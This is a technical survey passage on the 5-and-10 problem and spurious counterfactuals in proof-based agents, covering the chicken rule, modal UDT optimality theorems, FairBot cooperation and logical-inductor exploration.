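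The oracle removes the need for a length limit on the search, which Slepnev calls "a magic constant in the code" because nothing in U determines it. If PA is consistent, the oracle also prevents PA from proving which bill the agent takes in step 3. PA would first have to prove that step 1 finds nothing, which would amount to proving its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. By contrast, a program with a length limit always stops, so a proof in PA can trace its run and establish what it does, though the proof may be very long.

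Benson-Tilsen calls the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution". The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. The rule can also make the agent miss a good outcome, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

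### Searching from the best outcome down

The agent in Slepnev's arithmetical version of Newcomb's problem, which searches from the best outcome down, has no explicit chicken rule. Agents of this design are known as modal UDT:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each act a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o": return a
return a default act
```

The name comes from provability logic, a modal logic for reasoning about □. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) defines the agent in this logic, and Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate programs with oracles into it. The translation is useful because a mechanical procedure can decide what such an agent does.

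The 5-and-10 problem is small enough to work out by hand. Let T be the sentence "the agent takes the $10". The agent receives 10 exactly when it takes the $10, so T can also stand for receiving 10.

If the agent considers the $5 bill first, it starts by checking whether PA proves "if not T, then T", which is logically equivalent to T, the statement that it takes the $10. So the agent takes the $5 if and only if PA proves that it takes the $10. It therefore follows the chicken rule, although the rule isn't written into its program. If PA proved T, then T would be false, so PA doesn't prove T if it is sound. The agent then checks whether PA proves "if T, then T". PA does, so the agent takes the $10. In symbols, T ↔ ¬□T, which makes T a Gödel sentence, true but not provable in PA.

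If the agent asks about the $10 bill first, then T ↔ □(T → T), and the answer is immediately yes. PA can verify this, so it proves T, which means it also proves that the agent doesn't take the $5 and therefore every implication that begins with taking the $5. These still include spurious counterfactuals such as "taking the $5 yields 10" and "taking the $5 yields 0", but the agent has already taken the $10. A comment on Slepnev's post correctly states the general result that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

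Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take some act a. Then PA also proves that a leads to every outcome on the list, including the best one, so the agent acts while it is still at the top of the list. Since PA is sound, the agent can't take a. It must take another act for which PA proves the best outcome, and soundness guarantees that it gets that outcome.

The naive agent was also right about the act it took, since taking the $5 did yield 5. It went wrong by comparing this with a statement about the $10 that it never tested. An agent that searches from the best outcome down makes no such comparison. It acts on a single implication, whose antecedent its own act makes true. A limit on proof length therefore does less damage to this agent. If U is convoluted, the agent may miss the proof that taking the $10 yields 10 and settle for the $5, but it won't do so because of a spurious proof that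 the $10 is worthless.

According to Benson-Tilsen, if the agent's designer knows which acts and payoffs are possible but not which act leads to which payoff, the only order that guarantees the best available payoff is one that starts with the best possible payoff for every act. This result assumes a simple universe that responds only to the act. Separate optimality theorems cover the wider class of fair problems.

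### Judging another agent's options

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* considers the same proof search as a possible definition of "the best available action". A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible, such as "if this program returned 10" when the program returns 5. The paper's other attempt uses a graph like FDT's and, as with FDT, how to derive the graph is an open question. Proof search seems to make a graph unnecessary.

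One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. The agent gets 3 if it alone defects, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. Its search finds no proof that either act brings 3, but it finds a proof that cooperating brings 2, so the agent cooperates. The proof needs no separate assumption that the opponent is a copy, because that follows from the two programs' code.

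A definition of the best act should also work for agents other than the one using it. Soares and Fallenstein let the acts High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and ask which act is best for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it did, the outcome would be 3. If the search considers Med before High, it selects Med as the best act. The program returns Low whatever anyone proves about it, so nothing blocks the spurious implication. An agent that applies the search to itself is protected because it would act on such a proof.

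Soares and Fallenstein call the failure "troubling" and say it is not obvious that implications from "A() = a" are the right way to formalise counterpossibles. The example seems to justify at least that much doubt. The chicken rule and the best-first search prevent certain proofs from arising, or from mattering, when an agent reasons about itself, but they don't help it work out what would follow from an act that somebody else is certain not to take.

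### Intervening on the act

A causal graph of the 5-and-10 problem needs only one arrow, from the act to the payoff. The operation do(take 10) gives a payoff of $10, and do(take 5) gives $5. The agent's knowledge about its own choice is irrelevant, because an intervention deletes whatever determined the act. CDT therefore takes the $10 without an oracle.

The same thing can be done with programs by replacing A inside U with the constant program "return 10" and running the result. Benson-Tilsen notes that this would evaluate every option correctly in a universe that depends only on the agent's action. Another way is to withhold A's source code from the proof search, so that PA can't deduce what A returns. According to a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, this works "by reintroducing a cartesian barrier", a clean separation between the decision process and the rest of the world.

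The usual objection to replacing A with a constant program is that this is plain CDT, and that it gives up the problems that people invented proof-based agents to solve. In Newcomb's problem, the universe program calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If the constant program replaces A only in the line for the choice, the prediction stays fixed and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. If it replaces A in both lines, one-boxing wins, but somebody must first have marked both lines as places where the agent occurs. This second procedure is closer to FDT than to CDT, and it needs the same input as FDT, a map of everything that depends on the agent's decision function.

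Proof-based agents were supposed to work without being told which part of the world is the agent. In a discussion of the oracle model, Slepnev points out that if U were replaced by a scrambled program that PA can prove equivalent, the agent would discover the equivalence itself and one-box as before. A substitution that looks for the name "A" in the code would miss a copy written in another programming language. So do(take 10) handles the choice between the two bills easily because someone has already separated the agent from its world, and that separation causes no problems when there is a single agent and no copies.

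### Which part of the method is at fault

The time limit can't fully explain the failure, because agents with an oracle can fail too. If the naive agent uses an oracle to check whether PA proves a sentence with x > y, the Löbian derivation goes through more easily than before, because step 2 no longer depends on the length of the proof. Benson-Tilsen's agent also has an oracle and takes the $5 under a bad search order. Slepnev's idealised agent, with an oracle and no time limit, handles the two bills correctly, but the idealised agents that succeed also use the chicken rule or search from the best outcome down.

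In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a response to a post by Jessica Taylor, Chris Leong attributes spurious counterfactuals to "an attempt to hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if" so that existing proof systems can be used. Leong finds it impressive how far this approach goes, but unsurprising that it has limits. Almost any other approach would avoid the 5-and-10 problem, so avoiding it does not show that a formalism handles counterfactuals well. Leong would rather see proposals defended by philosophical argument.

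Mathematics offers some support for separating the two kinds of "if". Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, asks what would follow if some algorithm could solve the validity problem, which is to determine whether a formula of first-order logic is true under every interpretation. No algorithm can solve it. Jenny counts it as true that an algorithm could then also solve the halting problem, but as false that one could then decide arithmetical truth. Both statements would be true if read as material conditionals. However, computability theory has a precise account of what one could compute given a device that solves an unsolvable problem, while decision theorists have no agreed counterpart for "if A() returned 10".

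To filter out spurious counterfactuals while keeping the material conditional, a commenter on Slepnev's oracle model suggested dismissing "if X, then Y" whenever X has a refutation, or Y a proof, that is shorter than any proof of the conditional. Slepnev replied that one could set a Löbian trap for this test by changing the formal system to lengthen some proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example that defeats the test without any such change. Act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 yields 5. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes act 2.

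By the definitions, the agent takes act 1 exactly if PA is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes act 1, the payoff is 0. It can't prove that the agent won't take act 1, because it would then prove its own consistency. Nor can it prove that the payoff is 0, because that is true only if PA is inconsistent, and a sound PA proves no falsehoods. The suggested test would therefore count the conditional as genuine. Yet PA is consistent, and most people would say that act 1 would have paid 10. The material conditional can thus give the wrong answer even when PA can't refute the act, which strengthens Leong's case.

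Taylor replied that the problem isn't confined to proofs. An EDT agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no defined expected value for taking the $10. CDT avoids this by supposing that something physically impossible happens, and Taylor describes a demon that destroys the universe whenever a law of physics is violated. The demon never acts, so it should make no difference, but the CDT agent expects every act that the laws of physics rule out to lead to the universe's destruction. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, but maintained that it is hard only within systems vulnerable to it.

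Demski and Garrabrant take the broader view that the difficulty affects many common methods of reasoning, because an agent that knows enough about itself finds that one of its options is inconsistent with what it knows. Adding uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still go through the usual derivation within that 95%.

If an agent is uncertain about how it will act, its conditional probabilities are defined, but they may still be the wrong ones to use. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go badly. The agent therefore expects a bad outcome conditional on going right, and this expectation is accurate as evidence. But if it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing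 about where the right path leads. Making the agent occasionally try each path supplies some of the missing information but creates other difficulties for logical inductors.

An intervention avoids the cosmic ray problem, since do(go right) changes the direction and leaves the circuits intact. So the broader diagnosis applies to methods that add the act to what the agent believes, whether as a premise in a proof or as a condition on a probability. Leong is right that the Löbian derivation depends on the material conditional. But an EDT agent doesn't use that conditional, and if it is certain of taking the $5, it is no better able to find out what the $10 is worth.

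## Fair problems and what the optimality theorems show

Modal UDT, the agent that searches for proofs from the best outcome down, takes the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem. Finding out whether it does well in general means comparing it with every rival theory on every problem, which requires defining "theory" and "problem". Benja Fallenstein defined both in provability logic and proved that modal UDT is optimal on a large class of problems, though in a weaker sense than "optimal" suggests.

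### Formulas with a slot for each other

Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), is ordinary propositional logic plus the operator □. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, logicians use it to study what arithmetical theories can express, in a restricted language, about their own provability. A formula of GL can't mention numbers or programs. But as Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form, and a computer can decide which formulas GL proves.

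Fallenstein's definitions are:

- An **agent** is a list of formulas, one for each act, such that GL proves that exactly one of them is true.
- A **universe** is a similar list with one formula for each outcome, from best to worst.
- A **decision problem** is a universe with a slot for an agent.
- A **decision theory** is an agent with a slot for a universe.

A problem can use the agent's act directly, just as the universe program U calls A. But a theory can mention the universe only inside □, just as A can reason about U but can't run it.

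Substituting a theory and a problem into each other gives a circular definition, because the act depends on what is provable about the outcome and the outcome depends on the act. A circular definition can have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or too many, like p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic rules out both failures when p occurs only inside □ on the right-hand side. In that case a solution exists, a program can compute it, and PA proves any two solutions equivalent. For example, by Löb's theorem, p ↔ □p holds only for sentences that PA proves, and p ↔ ¬□p holds only for sentences that PA proves equivalent to its own consistency. Since a theory mentions its universe only inside □, every pairing of a theory with a problem has exactly one act and one outcome, so "how well theory T does on problem P" is well defined.

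### What makes a problem fair

A problem could simply fine every agent whose code contains a certain line, and no theory should have to do well on that. Fallenstein therefore singles out problems that pay for the act alone. A problem P is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b stand for any two agents. That is, if two agents take the same act, they get the same outcome. Any problem that mentions the agent's act only outside □ meets this condition.

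Not every problem meets this condition. In GL, a formula inside □ can be replaced with an equivalent one only if GL proves the equivalence, and two agents can take the same act without PA being able to prove that they do. Suppose that one agent always one-boxes, and another one-boxes if PA is consistent and otherwise two-boxes. PA is consistent, so both one-box. A predictor who runs the agent treats them alike, but one who fills the large box only if PA proves that the agent will one-box does not, because PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the second agent will one-box.

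| Agent | Its act | Predictor runs the agent | Predictor looks for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes if PA is consistent | One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Newcomb's problem is fair when written as the program U and unfair when the predictor relies on proofs, although the same story describes both versions. Some causal decision theorists object that the problem rewards irrationality, and the fairness of U doesn't address their objection. They mean that it rewards an irrational act, and extensionality only rules out rewards based on anything other than the act.

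### Evil problems

Even a fair problem can be tailored to defeat a particular theory. A contributor to the forum LessWrong known as drnickbone described in words how to do this for any theory, and Fallenstein turned the description into formulas. Let T be the theory. The problem E works out which act T takes in E itself, and pays less to any agent that does the same:

```
def E():
    return 5 if A() == (the act T takes in E) else 10
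```

E refers to itself only through T, which mentions its universe only inside □, so by the fixed-point theorem T has a well-defined act t in E. The problem uses A's own act only outside □, so it is provably extensional. An agent gets 5 if it takes t and 10 if it takes any other act. T takes t, so it does worse than a trivial agent that always takes some other act. Since this construction works for any T, no theory is optimal on every fair problem.

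With two acts, one can work through modal UDT's search by hand and see that it takes act 1 if it considers act 1 before act 2. E is then in effect a 5-and-10 problem in which act 1 yields 5 and act 2 yields 10, and modal UDT takes the 5. No spurious proof is involved. PA proves that modal UDT gets 5 in E whatever it does, because E compares modal UDT's act with itself. But PA can't prove which act modal UDT takes, so it can't prove which act would get another agent 10.

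There are two ways to ask whether an agent could have done better. One, which the optimality theorems use, is to replace it with a different agent, and in E some replacements get 10. The other is to ask what would have happened if the same agent had acted differently, in which case E would still have found a match and paid 5. Fallenstein notes that evil problems look much less troubling in the second sense.

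Paul Christiano replied that problems of this kind rely on a computational trick. To find the winning act, a rival has to work out what T does and then think a little longer, so it is hardly surprising that the rival does better. If T learned what the rival had decided, it could do equally well. This reply applies to rivals that win by working out the answer, but not to every winner. An agent that always takes act 2 beats modal UDT in E without computing anything, though it wins by luck and would lose in the evil problem of a theory that takes act 2.

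He also suggested that a theory might escape by randomising, provided that the payoffs can't depend on how the coin lands. But drnickbone's original post already had a version of the problem for theories that randomise. It offers at least three acts and pays the top prize for the one that T is least likely to take, so T wins at most a third of the time, while an agent that always takes that act wins every time. Newcomb's problem allows a similar trick if the predictor simulates a UDT agent regardless of who is choosing. The UDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

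### The optimality theorem

An evil problem is designed to make a particular agent fail, so the agent is fixed before the problem. Fallenstein's theorem reverses this order, fixing the problem first and then choosing the agent's axioms. UDT(φ) denotes modal UDT searching for proofs in PA plus an extra axiom φ. By the theorem, for every provably extensional problem there is a true formula φ such that UDT(φ) gets the best outcome that any agent can get.

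1. By extensionality, each act i leads to a single outcome f(i), whichever agent takes it.
2. Let φ state, for each act i, that an agent that always takes i gets f(i). This is true by the definition of f.
3. Let j\* be the best attainable outcome and i\* the first act that leads to it. If UDT(φ) takes i\*, it does the same as an agent that always takes i\*, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome, which φ identifies as j\*. This argument works inside PA + φ, so the search finds a proof that i\* leads to j\*, unless it has already stopped.
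4. To stop earlier, it would have to prove that some act leads to an outcome better than j\*, or that an act before i\* leads to j\*. It would then take that act. Since PA + φ proves only truths, it would get the outcome it had proved, which contradicts the choice of j\* or of i\*.

The axiom φ gives UDT(φ) the true map from acts to outcomes, and the theorem shows that UDT(φ) then picks the best act. This isn't quite trivial, because the naive agent took the $5 even though PA could prove both true payoffs. Step 4 shows that no spurious proof can mislead UDT(φ) in this way. But the theorem doesn't explain how an agent would come to know φ, which is the whole difficulty in an evil problem.

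Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* follows up a suggestion by Christiano and proves a stronger theorem. For any rival theory and any provably extensional problem, if φ is true and PA + φ proves which act the rival takes and what outcome it gets, then UDT(φ) does at least as well as the rival. The proof is nearly the same. If the rival takes act i and gets outcome j, then by extensionality UDT(φ) can prove that i would give it j too, so its search stops at j or at an outcome at least as good. This makes Christiano's reply precise, because the axiom φ now only has to let the agent predict what its rival will do.

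A comment on that post describes a further simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, and ¬□□⊥ means that PA remains consistent with ¬□⊥ added as an axiom. PA+n is PA with the version of this axiom that has n boxes. For every formula of GL without variables, some PA+n proves or refutes it, a fact that the comment traces to a textbook by the logician George Boolos. Modal UDT therefore needs only a strong enough consistency axiom, not an axiom about the particular problem or rival. Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

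In modal UDT's evil problem, PA+2 proves that the original agent takes act 1. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+2 can therefore prove that act 2 yields 10, and it takes act 2. This stronger agent counts as a different decision theory and has its own evil problem, which an agent searching in PA+4 can solve, and so on. For each fair problem, PA+n is strong enough for some n, but no single n works for all of them, so the optimality theorem and the evil problems don't contradict each other.

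I would be a mistake to dismiss the improved theorem as another answer key.

Its axioms contain no information about the problem, and anyone who trusts PA has good reason to accept all of them. The designer still has to know how large n must be, and the agent still needs an oracle. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Kenny Easwaran had earlier proved a more complicated version for agents with a limit on proof length.

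### Running the agent and predicting it by proof

These theorems cover only problems that are provably extensional. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that optimality fails for very simple problems that use the agent's act inside □. The agent can take act a or act b, and the outcome is good or bad:

- **Universe 1** is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- **Universe 2** is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes b.

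An agent that always takes a wins in universe 1, and one that always takes b wins in universe 2. No modal decision theory wins in both.

1. Suppose that theory T wins in both. Then PA proves that T takes a in universe 1 and b in universe 2, so PA proves that T acts differently in the two.
2. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and every formula that begins with □ would be true. T mentions its universe only inside □, so it would take the same act in both universes. PA can prove this conditional.
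3. From steps 1 and 2, PA proves that it is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which it isn't. So T can't win in both.

Stronger axioms for the agent don't help, because UDT(φ) is also a modal theory. But step 2 of the proof depends on the rule that a theory may mention its universe only inside □. An ordinary program could compare its universe's source code with a stored copy of universe 1 and return a if they match and b if they don't. PA could prove what the program returns in each case by tracing its execution. So an agent can win in both universes, but not if it learns about its universe only through proofs.

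Modal UDT can also fail on a single problem of this kind. In Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, act 2 yields 5, and act 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take act 1, in which case it yields 0. PA proves only truths, so any agent that takes act 1 gets 10. But modal UDT takes act 2, because PA proves that act 1 would yield 0. This proof exists because of modal UDT's built-in chicken rule. PA can show that the agent would take act 1 only if PA had proved that it wouldn't, and act 1 would then yield 0. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 takes act 1 and gets 10, but a similar problem exists for each stronger system.

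### Cooperation between programs that read each other

A player who predicts by proof can also make cooperation possible. In the program version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each submit a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it cooperates or defects. The payoffs range from 3 for defecting alone down to 0 for cooperating alone, as in the earlier example with two copies of one program.

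CliqueBot, an old solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It defects against a program that behaves identically but is written in another language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

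When two FairBots meet, each one's move seems to depend on a proof about the other, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. Slepnev was the first to show that they cooperate. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does.

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. PA can verify this, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
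3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code, or even to search for proofs in the same formal system, but it does depend on what FairBot does by default. A program could instead cooperate unless PA proves that its opponent defects. If PA proved that two such programs both defect, both would find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, which also shows that two FairBots cooperate, these two programs therefore do defect.

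FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and is as unexploitable as FairBot. The second condition uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't show that it has no such proof without proving its own consistency.

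Playing against FairBot resembles universe 1, since FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other player defects would resemble universe 2. By LaVictoire's argument, no modal agent can get both opponents to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues describe further obstacles to defining a best program. Their TrollBot cooperates only with programs that PA proves to cooperate with DefectBot, so programs that sensibly defect against DefectBot lose its cooperation. Opponents in another family cooperate only after a delay, meaning that they rely on consistency axioms further and further up the PA+n series. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with only finitely many of them.

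Real programs also have to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths, which implies that two FairBots with a search limit of k cooperate once k is large enough. How large k must be is an open question. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks mathematicians to work on it because an explicit bound would tell us what search limit is enough, while the current result shows only that one exists. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised these bounded games in the proof checker Lean. Where an outcome depends on an unsettled question about proof length, their theorem includes that dependence as an explicit condition.

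FairBot "solves" the Prisoner's Dilemma in the sense that two people who submit it both get 2, and neither could get more by submitting something else. This is because an opponent that FairBot cooperates with must itself cooperate, and gets 2, while any other opponent gets at most 1. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note, so the theorem doesn't show that rational players will choose FairBot. FairBot also doesn't choose by comparing the consequences of its acts, as modal UDT does, since payoffs don't appear in its code. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because the perfectly reliable exchange of source code is so artificial.

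## Logical induction and the value of acts not taken

When FairBot's search is limited, it can't use a proof that is slightly too long for it to find. An agent with limited time might do better with degrees of belief in sentences it has neither proved nor refuted. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for these. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and a sentence must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated any digits of π.

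"Logical Induction" proposes the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns prices to mathematical sentences and revises those prices day by day. An agent can use the prices to estimate what each act would bring, without proving it. Such an agent avoids the Löbian derivation but can still take the $5 rather than the $10.

### A market in mathematical sentences

On day n, every sentence φ has a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.7 represents 70% confidence in φ. A slow deductive process releases theorems, and by day n it might have released every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

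Traders are programs that read the price history and issue orders to buy and sell. A trader's orders for day n must be computable in time polynomial in n, and they must vary continuously with the prices. Without continuity, there might be no stable price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at or above it would trade at every price, whereas a continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. An agent that acts on the prices creates the same kind of circularity, since the prices include predictions of its act.

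Suppose that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and that a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day t, the trader has risked at most about t × $0.50, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings over time are bounded below but not above. A value is possible if some assignment of truth values gives it and agrees, by propositional logic, with the theorems released so far. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process, though the one they construct is far too slow to use.

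Many good properties follow from this condition. For example, if an efficient program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy when the price was below, say, 0.99 and collect once the theorem was proved.

But these guarantees concern the long run. A market is still a logical inductor if one sets all its prices on day 23 to zero. The guarantees therefore don't cover any single choice, so a decision problem for an inductor has to be a series of similar problems, one for each day.

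### The rich trader

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, writes the 5-and-10 problem as such a series. On day n the agent's act A_n is 5 or 10, and its payoff U_n is A_n/10, which makes the $5 worth 0.5 and the $10 worth 1. The agent follows this rule:

```
def A(n):
    if E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] > E_n[U_n | A_n = 10]: return 5
    return 10
```

Both expectations come from the day's prices. The conditional price of φ given ψ is P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), capped at 1. The expected payoff is the average conditional price of the sentences "U_n > 0", "U_n > 1/n", "U_n > 2/n" and so on up to "U_n > (n − 1)/n". This is evidential decision theory with market prices as the probabilities.

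One would like to prove that the agent ends up taking the $10. Garrabrant shows that this can't be proved for all inductors, by constructing one with which the agent ends up taking the $5. A single trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it spends everything on conditional contracts, which hold the expected payoff at about 0.5 given the $5 and about 0 given the $10. No other trader can afford to move these prices, so the agent takes the $5 and gets 0.5, just as the rich trader bet. The contracts about the $10 lapse, because their condition is false. The trader has lost nothing and does the same the next day. (If the market learns the results more slowly than that, the trader can use widely spaced days.)

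A trader can build this kind of conditional contract using only ordinary shares. Let T be "the agent takes the $10", with price p, and let H be "the agent takes the $10 and gets a high payoff", with price q × p. The conditional price of a high payoff given T is then q. The trader sells one share of H and spends the proceeds, q × p, on q shares of T. If the agent takes the $5, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the $10 and gets the high payoff, the trader owes $1 and collects q, a loss of 1 − q. That loss would be certain if the agent ever took the $10.

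The failure closely resembles that of the naive agent that searches for proofs:

| | Agent that searches for proofs | Agent that uses prices |
|---|---|---|
| The case against the $10 | PA proves that taking it yields 0 | Its conditional expected payoff is about 0 |
| Act | Takes the $5 | Takes the $5 |
| Why nothing corrects the mistake | An implication with a false "if" part is true | A contract with a false condition lapses |
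| Origin of the mistake | Löb's theorem and the agent's code | The starting wealth of one trader |

In both cases, the agent's act prevents the only test of its opinion about the $10. The failures differ, as the last row shows, because Löb's theorem implies that every agent of the naive design fails if its search is long enough. Garrabrant's agent fails only with some inductors, and the same code could take the $10 if the traders started with different fortunes. The proof-based agent also relies on a true statement, though a useless one. No theorem supports the rich trader's price, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that follows directly from the definition of U_n.

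### When the payoffs have proofs

Sam Eisenstat, replying to Garrabrant, observed that this last feature allows a repair. It requires the prices to obey propositional logic every day, and not merely in the limit. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, spell out this condition: tautologies have price 1, and if φ and ψ contradict each other, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices. Eisenstat also requires a price of 1 for everything already proved. The agent then takes the $10, for the following reasons:

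1. "If the agent takes the $10, its payoff is 1" has a short proof, so its price is 1.
2. The price of "the agent takes the $10 and its payoff is not 1" is therefore 0.
3. The price of "the agent takes the $10" is the sum of two prices, one for taking it with a payoff of 1 and one for taking it with some other payoff. Since the latter is 0, the conditional price of a payoff of 1 is exactly 1, provided that the act has a positive price.
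4. By the same reasoning the $5 has an expected payoff of about 0.5, so the agent takes the $10.

The proviso in step 3 is harmless. Garrabrant and colleagues set every conditional price to 1 when the condition has price zero, a convention they call nonstandard but convenient. An act with a price of exactly zero therefore gets the highest possible expected payoff, which works much like a chicken rule. The convention alone doesn't stop the rich trader, who only needs the price of taking the $10 to be small.

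Another commenter, cousin_it, noted that idealised proof-based agents can manage without an explicit chicken rule, and concluded that the problem seems to lie in the approximation rather than in what it approximates. This is fair for two bills with provable payoffs. But Eisenstat added that inductors are meant for a different situation, in which the agent can't prove in time what an act yields and has to generalise from experience. Most agents are in that situation. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent that is part of its environment doesn't receive that environment as a function from acts to outcomes, and "U_n = A_n/10" is such a function.

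Suppose that the payoff of the $10 takes so long to compute that the deductive process hasn't reached it by day n. The sentences "if the agent takes the $10 on day n, its payoff is 1" are still theorems, and an efficient program can still list them, so their prices tend to 1. But this doesn't guarantee the right conditional expected payoff. If the implication has a price of 0.999 and the act has a price of 0.001, the remaining 0.001 may belong entirely to the case in which the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing, so the conditional expected payoff of the $10 is 0. As long as the agent keeps taking the $5, the price of taking the $10 also tends to zero, so the implication's price can approach 1 while the conditional price stays wherever the rich trader holds it. This is the same problem with the material conditional as before, since it can be nearly certain merely because its "if" part is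 nearly impossible.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped but had not proved that an inductor would have sensible beliefs about impossible suppositions, much as a mathematician in 1993 could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Their theorem that a conditioned inductor is still an inductor applies when the condition is fixed or when conditions are added to a growing list. It does not cover a new false condition every day.

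A commenter called William_S asked whether the example, which depends on a trader that happens to be rich and perverse, was representative. Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question. Garrabrant's construction rules out a general theorem that agents using logical inductors take the $10, but it doesn't show how often an inductor would go wrong.

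William_S also suggested trying to bankrupt the rich trader by adding traders who would bet enough on every act to keep its price above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work because the contracts lapse whenever the agent doesn't take the $10, whatever probability the market assigned to taking it. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

### Exploration

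Garrabrant's repair does this by adding two lines to the agent, where ε is a small positive number:

```
def A(n):
    if P_n[A_n = 5]  < ε: return 5
    if P_n[A_n = 10] < ε: return 10
    if E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] > E_n[U_n | A_n = 10]: return 5
    return 10
```

The market supplies something like a coin toss for an agent that has no coin. If the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls below ε, the agent takes it, and anyone who bought at that price makes a large profit. An agent that otherwise prefers the $5 therefore can't keep that price below ε for long. The price hovers around ε, and the agent takes the $10 on about that share of days, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict. The rich trader's contracts settle on those days. If it holds the conditional price of a high payoff at 0.1, it loses 90 cents on every contract and eventually runs out of money.

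The resulting guarantee, as Garrabrant states it, is that the lower density of taking the $5 is at most ε. The share of days on which the agent has taken the $5 therefore keeps returning to about ε or less, though it may rise in between. The calibration theorems for inductors similarly guarantee that average prices match the frequency of truth infinitely often, but they guarantee a match in the limit only if that frequency converges.

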